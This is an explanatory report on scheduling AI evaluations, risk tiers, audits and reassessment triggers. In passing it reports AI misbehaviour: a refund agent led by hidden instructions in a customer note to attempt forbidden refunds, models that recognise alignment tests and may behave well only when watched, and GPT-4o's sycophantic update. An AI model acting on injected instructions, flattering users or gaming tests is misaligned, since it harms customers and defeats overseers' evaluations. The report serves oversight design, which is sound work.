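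Controls have four levels. At L0 a control merely exists, at L1 someone has reviewed its design, at L2 it has met a target in tests, and at L3 an independent party has verified those tests. The first rule that matches decides the tier:

| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| TR1 | Consequence class 3 or 4, and controls below L2, or stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may be slower than the harm | T1 |
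| TR2 | Class 4 or irreversible harm, with verified controls, current evidence and fast detection | T2, never lower |
| TR3 | Class 3, with verified controls and current evidence | T2 |
| TR4 | Class 2, broad exposure, and weak controls or evidence | T2 |
| TR5 | Any other class 2 pathway, or class 1 with broad exposure and weak controls | T3 |
| TR6 | Everything else | T4 |

Each tier has a schedule, and a limit on how long an authorisation to operate can last before somebody has to renew it:

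| Tier | Automated signal check | Human review | Retest of controls | Maximum authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

T1 and T2 also require independent verification once per period. If an organisation can't afford all the checks, it funds those for the highest tiers first and reports the unfunded checks to its governance committee. It may not move a system to a lower tier to save money.

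Srivastava calls the cadences illustrative and says he did not derive them from data. He also has not tested his hypothesis that sorting systems by consequence prevents more harm than spreading checks evenly or focusing them on the most frequent failures. The cadences are best treated as a starting point that each organisation has to justify for itself.

Suppose a wrong transfer by the payment agent would be a class 3 harm, and a server outside the model enforces a spending limit that nobody has tested. TR1 puts the agent in T1, so its authorisation lasts at most 90 days. Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent shows how much testing the limit would need before it could count. The target is that at most 10% of forced over-limit attempts get through. Twenty-five attempts without a success aren't enough, because the true rate could still be as high as 13.7%. Sixty attempts without a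 success lower that bound to 6%. A similar result for the payment agent could move it to T2, where the limit is 180 days. But if transfers clear in seconds and staff don't read the report until the next morning, the harm happens before they can detect it, and TR1 keeps the agent in T1.

The rules also have a gap that can shorten the maximum authorisation when a control is shown to work. For example, an agent might show one customer's account data to another, a moderate (class 2) and irreversible harm with few people exposed. While the control is untested, TR1 doesn't apply, because it covers only classes 3 and 4, and TR5 puts the pathway in T3. Once the control is verified, TR2 moves the pathway up to T2, which cuts the maximum authorisation from 365 days to 180. Treating every irreversible harm as class 3 or above would fix this.

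The in-house frontier model shows a larger omission, which is that the five judgments don't include model capability. Capability can affect the tier only if the assessor thinks of a pathway that depends on it, and Srivastava acknowledges that people can list only the pathways they imagine. A developer that thought only of coding errors might put its most capable model in T3. It would be safer to assign a second tier based on capability tests and use the higher of the two. The World Internet Conference report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. For an in-house model, that should mean testing before staff start using it.

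### Claimed controls and random audits

R-BED has two safeguards against setting a tier too low. One is that a control never lowers the consequence class. Good evidence about a control can move a serious pathway from T1 to T2, but a severe or irreversible pathway can go no lower than T2. In the refund example, hidden instructions in a customer note still led the agent to attempt forbidden refunds after the fix, and only the new server check stopped them. If a later update broke that check, the original danger would return at once. If the tier had fallen as soon as the company installed the check, there would be fewer tests to detect the failure.

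Srivastava would likewise give credit for human approval only after testers had slipped known errors into the reviewers' normal workload and measured how many the reviewers caught.

The other safeguard is to audit some systems at random, whatever their tier. A system that nobody checks produces no evidence that its tier is wrong, so a low tier can seem correct even when it isn't. Srivastava reserves part of the audit budget for random draws and classes silence from an unmonitored pathway as "Unresolved".

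The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, already does something similar. OSHA's *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025) describes a programme that sends inspectors mainly to workplaces with the highest rates of injury and illness. Employers report those rates themselves, so a dangerous workplace could avoid inspection by underreporting injuries. According to the National Law Review, OSHA therefore also inspects random samples of workplaces with low rates, to verify their data, and of workplaces that failed to report.

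A modest number of random audits can reveal that systems are in the wrong tier. Suppose a bank has 200 AI systems in its lowest tier and ten of them belong in a higher one. If it audits 20 at random, it has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it audits 29 and finds none in the wrong tier, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% are misplaced. The auditors need to check the facts behind each tier, such as which tools the system can really use, because rerunning the system's usual tests wouldn't reveal a permission that someone left off the form. Random audits of the higher tiers are useful too, since they can find systems that get more checking than they need.

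None of this applies to a system that was never put in a tier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives such agents the status "unprofiled" and requires the bank to fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk. The bank has to find these agents first, and it could look in departments that have declared no AI, much as OSHA samples employers that failed to report.

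## Setting the time between scheduled evaluations

Srivastava did not derive R-BED's monthly, quarterly and yearly retests from data, so an organisation that has sorted its systems into tiers still needs a way to choose its intervals. Two short calculations give a starting point. One is for a model whose capabilities are growing towards a dangerous level, such as the in-house frontier model, and the other is for a system that occasionally develops ordinary faults, such as the hospital's scribe.

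### How long a safety margin lasts

The safety margin is the gap between the capability that testers last measured and the level at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the developer measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is *g<sup>t</sup>* times what it was. If the threshold is *m* times the present level, the developer reaches it when *g<sup>t</sup>* = *m*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

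$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes an example that gives two values for *g*. A developer that triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year has *g* = 3 × 3 = 9. A developer that progresses twice as fast makes two years of that progress in one, so *g* = 9 × 9 = 81. A fourfold margin lasts 7.6 months at the slower rate and 3.8 months at the faster one.

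The interval between evaluations has to be shorter than that, because the developer needs time to finish the tests and then to strengthen its safeguards. If these take *a* and *r* years, the longest safe interval is

$$T_{\max} = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} - a - r$$

If the tests take one month and the safeguards take two, the interval can be 4.6 months at ninefold growth but only 24 days at 81-fold growth. Doubling the rate of progress halves how long the margin lasts but cuts the interval by 83%, because the tests and safeguards take as long as before. No team can run a month-long evaluation every 24 days for long, so the developer would have to start on the safeguards before test results showed they were needed, or slow down.

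Weak testing, like fast growth, shortens the time the safety margin lasts. If the testers used poor prompts and the model's real capability is twice what they measured, the fourfold margin is really twofold, and at ninefold growth a year it lasts 3.8 months.

The margin and the growth rate must be on the same scale. Some capability indexes use points instead of multiples, and for these the number of years a margin lasts is its size in points divided by the points gained per year. Epoch AI, a research group whose index combines many benchmarks, scored OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026. That is about 13 points a year, so a five-point margin would last less than five months. On either scale, someone still has to choose the threshold, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation.

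### The cheapest interval

The hospital's scribe may never come near a dangerous capability, but an update could make it drop doses from its notes. Suppose each evaluation costs *c*, new faults arise *λ* times a year on average, and a fault does harm worth *h* for every year that nobody notices it. A hospital that evaluates every *T* years pays *c/T* a year for evaluations. A fault can arise at any time between two evaluations, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The total cost per year is

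$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, $-c/T^2 + \lambda h/2$, is zero, which gives

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

In an invented example, an evaluation costs a hospital $10,000, a fault arises once every two years, and an unnoticed fault does $640,000 of harm a year. The best interval is the square root of 20,000/320,000, which is a quarter of a year. The hospital then spends $40,000 a year on evaluations and loses another $40,000 to faults. Evaluating every six months, or every six weeks, would raise the total from $80,000 to $100,000, which isn't much considering that the fault rate *λ* and the harm *h* are guesses. Evaluating once a year would raise it to $170,000. A hospital that misjudges the harm by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by only a factor of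 two.

Under the formula, hospitals that share the cost of an audit should also repeat it more often. In the earlier example, each hospital paid $10,000 because 50 of them split a $500,000 audit. With the same faults and harm, a hospital that paid for the whole audit alone would do best to repeat it only every 21 months.

All this assumes that harm builds up steadily and can be measured in money. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even one day past the threshold may be too long. In that case, the margin formula should set the limit on the time between evaluations, however expensive the tests are.

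### Tests that miss faults

Suppose each evaluation catches a given fault with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier ones. Finding the fault takes 1/*p* evaluations on average. The first comes half an interval after the fault arises and the others follow one interval apart, so the fault lasts for $T(1/p - 1/2)$ on average. The best interval becomes

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}\cdot\frac{p}{2-p}}$$

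More frequent testing can make up for a weaker test, but the total cost is higher. If the hospital's test catches half the faults, its best interval falls from three months to 1.7 months, and its total cost rises to about $139,000 a year.

Repeating a test can't make up for its misses if it misses the same faults every time. Suppose the test always catches half of the possible kinds of fault and never catches the other half. After four evaluations, half the faults remain, whereas independent tests would have left only 6%. The faults the test misses do the same harm whatever the interval, so the choice depends only on the faults it can catch, for which the best interval is 4.2 months. The hospital should test less often than it would with a perfect test, and spend the savings on a different kind of test, such as comparing notes with recordings.

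Tests of how AI models behave may well have blind spots of this kind. According to the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, three researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) and 36 tests of capability. They reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass monthly tests for years.

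### How Anthropic's schedule changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It also included a sixfold buffer below each dangerous threshold. A model that just met the buffer could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that leaves 2.2 months for testing and stronger safeguards.

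In practice, Anthropic could not measure the buffer, *m* in the margin formula. Its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy (available in Anthropic, 2026) reports that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that the available techniques could not predict one with confidence. Staff instead guessed from observation and rough forecasts. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities rose smoothly with scale.

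The same review reports that one round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit because the teams took extra time to draw out what the models could do. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic concluded that the three-month rule was pushing teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It extended the limit to six months, kept the fourfold compute rule and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results.

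Testing less often can be worthwhile if the extra time goes into preparing better tests. A test every three months that catches 40% of faults leaves each fault in place for six months on average. A test every six months gives the same average if it catches two thirds of them, which thorough preparation might achieve. But the model's capabilities grow more over the longer interval, which uses up more of the safety margin however good the tests are.

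Since February 2026, under version 3.0 and later versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses in between for some much more capable models. Each report covers the company's models, their safeguards and the overall level of risk. Since July, a report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication, so if the next report comes six months later, readers can be relying on information that is seven months old. If growth is ninefold a year, a fourfold margin would last slightly longer than those seven months. At 81-fold a year, it would run out more than three months before the next report.

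The policy sets deadlines for Anthropic to publish reports but not for it to run tests. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that these still rest largely on self-reporting. They also repeat Anthropic's own criticism of the earlier policy, that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold because crossing one could bring costly safeguards or even a pause. For the same reason, a developer that measures its own margin has an incentive to find a wide one.

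Other large developers have tied their tests more closely to models than to the calendar. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for evaluations before the release of a new frontier model, and for some internal agents and significant changes, but sets no maximum time between them. Google DeepMind's May 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* used numbers much like Anthropic's, aiming for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these numbers with a promise to test the most powerful models regularly, with alert thresholds low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next test. These thresholds provide a safety margin, but the framework gives no figure for its size or for the rate of growth. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying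 on one should check the current version.

Tying tests to releases works well while a company releases often. But a model that stays in service for a year may not be tested again in that time, even if its users learn much more about what it can do.

### Matching the schedule to the speed of change

A single interval for everything a company has to show will be too long for some of it and too short for the rest. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose setting a separate cadence for each claim, according to how quickly its subject changes:

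| Subject of the claim | Examples | Speed of change | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Governance, safety culture, incident response, security | Slow | Deep assessment every year or half-year |
| Technical and release decisions | Training runs, later training, releases, incidents | In steps | Review at each event |
| Behaviour in use | Responses through the programming interface, settings, user behaviour | Constant | Automated monitoring with alerts |

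The cost formula gives much the same pattern. Suppose an automated check of the scribe's settings costs $100 instead of $10,000, and the settings go wrong four times as often as the faults in the earlier example, with the same harm each time. The best interval then falls from three months to under five days.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give a similar ranking of how quickly findings from a company's internal audits go out of date. Findings about a model do so fastest, because prompting methods and ways around safeguards keep improving. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about governance last longest. In other industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits governance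 and stable infrastructure, but they would allow quarterly or half-yearly audits for models and the fastest-changing controls. They would use these more frequent audits sparingly, since an audit can take several weeks and its interviews and document requests take staff away from safety work.

They also separate how often a company audits each area from how often it reconsiders which areas matter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI carried out most of the work. An audit plan drawn up that summer could have had auditors examining the wrong areas by winter, even if every audit happened on time.

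Separate schedules can miss problems when a slow-changing claim depends on a fast-changing one. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. A yearly audit of its governance could have found no problems. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for combining the evidence from all the schedules. They also accept that the time between evaluations should depend on the possible harm and the uncertainty as well as the speed of change.

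### A test of fixed calendars

In November 2026, newly published data made it possible to check how a fixed calendar would cope with a change of pace. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

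*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With tests every six months, loss would fall by 0.011 between tests on the old trend and by 0.078 on the new one, which is nearly the whole gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To keep the fall between tests at 0.011, a developer would have to test every 26 days.

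The new pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used the delayed research and computing power all at once. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. If this was a one-time jump, a company that moved permanently to monthly tests would soon be wasting effort. But a fixed calendar based on average growth would still miss such jumps. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different concern, that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. The blogger thezvi reports this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts it.

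Testing whenever loss has fallen by a set amount, instead of by the calendar, could miss gains in capability. As Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures. A schedule based on loss would have called for a new test of GPT-4.5 but not of the more capable o3.

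If the loss data are right, capability indexes have the opposite problem. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why two such indexes show no break in trend where loss does. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers and reasoning.

Another METR investigation, this time of Anthropic, did find that capabilities were speeding up, though by much less than a factor of seven. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (the letters stand for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) reports METR's best guess that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's view of the causes. Applied to the ninefold baseline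 and the fourfold margin, with one month for tests and two for safeguards, that range makes a large difference:

| Speed compared with baseline | Growth per year (*g*) | Life of a fourfold margin | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 1.3 | 17 | 5.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 2 | 81 | 3.8 months | 24 days |
| 3 | 729 | 2.5 months | None |

In the bottom row the margin runs out before the developer can finish testing and respond, so no interval is short enough.

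Anthropic's Risk Report in August concluded that its models had not yet reached the company's threshold of doubled progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the models have now apparently reached it. METR may have judged the evidence differently, so two months of progress may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, under the six-month limit, the August conclusion could have stood until February.

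A calendar limit is still useful as a backstop because it requires no measurement and a developer can't dispute that the date has arrived. The better rule is to test after a set gain in capability or a set fall in loss, whichever comes first, and never later than a fixed date.

### Longer intervals for developers with clean records

Nadcap lets aerospace suppliers with clean records wait 24 months instead of 12 for the next audit, and an AI scheme could do something similar. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and visiting careful developers less often would give them more time for careless ones. Companies dislike the disruption of audits, so the prospect of fewer audits gives managers a reason to fix problems early. The cost formula also supports longer intervals for developers with good records, because the best interval doubles if a good record shows that faults arise a quarter as often.

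Showing that takes a very long record. If no fault appears in *n* years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year at 95% confidence, even if the tests would have caught every fault. The hospital would need 24 years without a fault to justify lengthening the interval from three months to six. Fifty hospitals using the same scribe could accumulate that record in about six months, but only for faults that arise separately at each hospital, such as a wrong local setting. A fault in the shared model would affect all of them at once, so it would count as a single event.

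The margin formula gives a stronger reason for caution because it doesn't include the developer's record. Even if a company handled every earlier model impeccably, its next model will approach the threshold at the same speed. The interval therefore has to shrink as the remaining margin shrinks, however good the record. A clean record may even come from tests that always miss the same fault.

Longer intervals therefore make more sense for governance and security procedures, which carry over from one model to the next, than for capability tests. After several good audits, a developer might have its governance checked every year instead of every six months, then return to six-month checks after one serious finding. The interval for capability tests should depend only on the margin and the rate of growth. Field experiments in other industries have examined whether companies take less care when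 inspectors come less often.

### Unannounced evaluations

A developer that knows the date of an evaluation can tighten its safeguards for that week or delay a risky change until the evaluators have gone. An unannounced check removes that opportunity. It also gives a more accurate picture of ordinary practice at honest companies, where people still prepare for inspections they know are coming.

The drawback of irregular checks is that they find accidental faults later. With a check every three months, a fault lasts 1.5 months on average before the next check. If an inspector instead chooses days completely at random, still averaging one check every three months, that wait doubles to three months, because some gaps are much longer than others and a fault is more likely to arise in a long gap than a short one. About one gap in seven would last more than six months.

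Choosing one random day within each quarter avoids most of this. The average delay is then 1.75 months, only about a week more than under a fixed schedule, and no gap can exceed six months. Port inspectors do something similar when they board a ship on any day within its inspection window. If a safety margin limits the time between evaluations, the longest possible gap has to fit within that limit. A limit of 4.6 months would mean one random check in each 2.3-month period.

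A deep evaluation of a frontier model is much harder to carry out by surprise, because the company has to provide secure access, computing power and help from its engineers, and the evaluators may need a month or more. Smaller checks are easier to do unannounced. An auditor can pull a random sample of logs, confirm which safeguards are currently on, or test the public product through an ordinary customer account. The hospital can make its own check less predictable by choosing the week's sample of notes after the clinicians have signed them.

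However, if a model recognises tests because the setting looks fake, it will recognise one just as easily when the date is random and the company does not know it in advance. To prevent this, evaluators would have to make the tasks look like ordinary work.

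## Changes and incidents that require an earlier reassessment

A supplier may replace its model the week after a test, so the buyer needs triggers for early reassessment in addition to any schedule, announced or unannounced. Triggers work best when each result comes with a written list of the conditions under which it remains valid. Someone can then check a change against the list instead of arguing afterwards about whether it mattered.

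Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" on this basis. The auditor records the validity conditions and what counts as a material change. When a material change happens, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until a review is complete. Aviation already has a version of this. An organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

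Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting. If a company made a material change every four weeks and each review took three weeks, its certificate would carry an "under review" flag three quarters of the time, and customers would soon ignore it. Accountants have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors haven't yet agreed how large a change in capability should trigger recertification.

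### R-BED's table of changes

Srivastava's rule that a change affects only the evidence that depends on it would limit this work. R-BED's register has an entry for each piece of evidence, with the configuration tested, the date, an owner and a review date. The entry also lists the components that the evidence depends on, such as the model, the prompt or a particular safeguard, and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone classes the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one and looks up the effect:

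| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but it can't support new decisions or wider permissions for the system. Invalid evidence can't support anything, and the claim it supported goes back to "Unresolved". If an authorisation relied on evidence that now needs a retest or is invalid, the decision-maker must reconsider that authorisation. Evidence with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch.

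Srivastava's invented refund agent has four pieces of evidence, and a new version of its model affects them like this:

| Evidence | Dependency on the model | Minor model update | Major model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server check blocks refunds over the limit | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Server check keeps customers' account data separate | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | Peripheral | No effect | Review |
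| Drill that times how fast staff detect a problem | None | No effect | No effect |

A minor update therefore requires one retest and one review instead of four new tests. But the result depends heavily on the declared dependencies, which Srivastava calls illustrative. Marking the model as critical to the first item is odd, because the server check is supposed to work whatever the model does. One defence is that a better model might find ways around the limit that the old one never tried. An assessor who didn't accept this could mark the dependency as peripheral, and then even a major update would need only a review. The result depends just as much on the size label, since a supplier that called every update a patch would never have to retest anything.

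An authorisation can also be stricter than the table. The refund agent's authorisation lapses on any change of model version, so even the minor update would end it.

### Small changes that add up

Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model the accumulation of many patches. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks, and each of 12 monthly patches cuts its success rate by 2%. If the evidence lists the patched components as relevant and not critical, no patch triggers even a review. After a year the success rate has fallen to

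$$0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$$

of its starting level. The safeguard now blocks about 75% of attacks, so five times as many get through as at the start.

Testing after each patch would hardly help if testers compared each version only with the one before. They would need about 1,900 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 93.1%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting the whole year's fall would take fewer than 50 attempts on each. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the last version that had a full assessment.

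Srivastava advises organisations to set a cumulative limit but doesn't suggest a figure. If each patch could cost up to a share *d* of the success rate, and the organisation will tolerate a total loss of *D*, the number of patches it can allow is

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-D)}{\ln(1-d)}$$

With *d* at 2% and *D* at 10%, *k* is 5.2, so the sixth patch should trigger a retest. Counting patches requires no testing, but *d* is a guess, so it would be safer to retest at the sixth patch or when a short test shows a 10% fall from the original level, whichever comes first. The count should include patches to every component the safeguard depends on, because a new prompt or a new filter can weaken it.

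### Definitions in law and company policy

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and needs another conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the term covers a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a customer or other third party made the change, that party takes on the provider's legal duties. The EU's general guide to product rules allows a provider to skip tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect, much as R-BED does. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's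 *EU AI Act*.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds new data and a video analysis feature and starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, that is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer's staff might use the supplier's settings page to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which affects who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data. The supplier might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Whether such changes count as substantial modifications depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated, so a provider can avoid later reassessments by defining that assessment broadly.

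The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. This works well for changes the company can describe in advance, such as retraining on scans from more hospitals. It works less well for a tool built on another company's language model, because the toolmaker can't describe future versions of that model.

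A planned change to one AI system can affect another that depends on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a system that estimates each patient's surgical risk and passes the score to a ward alarm, which uses it to set thresholds. The supplier recalibrates the risk score under its change plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Mondaq reports that draft European Commission guidelines treat linked systems as one when deciding whether they are high-risk, but Schnurr considers it unsettled who is responsible when one of them changes. The hospital can protect itself by listing the risk score as a dependency in its evidence for the alarm.

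Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses triggers based on capability and risk rather than on which component changed. Between its regular Risk Reports, the company publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes one for some models that only its staff use, within 30 days of deciding that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either from automated research or from pursuing the wrong goals where the stakes are high. Because the 30 days start when the company makes that decision, an in-house frontier model could be in use for much longer before anyone outside reads about its risks.

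Anthropic compares each model with those it has analysed, not just with the previous release, so several small gains can add up to a significant one, as under a cumulative limit. However, an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, also counts, so the baseline can rise a little with every model. An earlier commitment used a fixed baseline. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

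### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

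The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The effects of changes in a single release can therefore add up, as they can over a year of patches.

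OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. A stricter trigger would not have helped, because the update did trigger a reassessment, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The experts' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, which is a good reason to include some unscripted testing in every reassessment and to let the findings delay a release.

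The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A customer who ran tests on the first day of each month would have missed the episode. OpenAI concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

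Incidents like this should trigger a reassessment even when nobody knows of a change. Under Srivastava's default rules, if a serious kind of harm occurs, the system stops until a review is finished. If a safeguard against such harm fails its retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, and the system stops if that safeguard was the only barrier. Repeated near misses require a fix and an independent retest. Alerts that pile up faster than staff can read them also go to a higher authority. After a failure, the team must make at least one change to the evaluation, as OpenAI did when it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

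### When the supplier changes a hosted model

Most buyers use models that run on the provider's servers, and the provider can change the model, its safety filters or the server software without changing the name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the connections through which software reaches a hosted model, every hour for more than four months. It compared the probabilities each model gave to its next word or part of a word, and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

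A buyer can ask for a fixed version, which the provider agrees not to alter. This prevents planned changes to the model until the provider retires that version, but other parts can still change. *Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), cites three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while its interface stayed the same. One of them, a routing error, affected up to 16% of requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok.

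The contract should therefore require notice of changes to the prompts, filters and tools as well as the model. The notice should arrive early enough for the buyer to run tests, and it should identify the component that changed so that the buyer can use a table like R-BED's. An AI scribe's supplier can't give advance notice of a bug, and if it rents its model from another company, it can pass on only what that company discloses.

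Buyers can protect themselves with a short regression test, which repeats the same tasks to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting the requirements in advance, grouping the tasks by type of failure, and holding back an update if any group falls short, even if the average is acceptable. For a programming assistant, they suggest requiring that over 95% of database code passes its tests, all structured output has the right format, and no security violations occur.

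Chishti and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins was stable from one model to the next, but structured output often broke, and one model wrapped its answers in extra data that the prompt had not asked for. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change on the servers, but identical prompts also gave varying results in their trial, so the failure could have been chance.

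The hospital's test could be 100 recorded consultations in which staff already know every allergy and dose. The hospital should run it after every notice of a change, and regularly in between. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends continuous regression testing because monitors that track only error messages and response times can't detect worse answers. In its example, a travel assistant begins to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first, and no error appears. The paper also advises isolating the effect of each change when a model and its prompt change together, so that people can tell which one caused a problem.

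### Missed changes and false alarms

Chishti and colleagues chose their pass marks by intuition, and they note that strict marks cause false alarms while lenient ones miss real faults. The hospital can estimate how often each would happen. Suppose the scribe normally makes a serious error in 5% of the test consultations, and the hospital orders a full evaluation whenever at least ten of the 100 consultations contain one. If results vary independently from week to week, a weekly test gives a false alarm 2.8% of the time, or about three times in two years. At the earlier price of $10,000 for a full evaluation, false alarms cost about $15,000 a year. If an update doubles the error rate, each test has a 55% chance of catching it, so detection takes just under two weeks on average.

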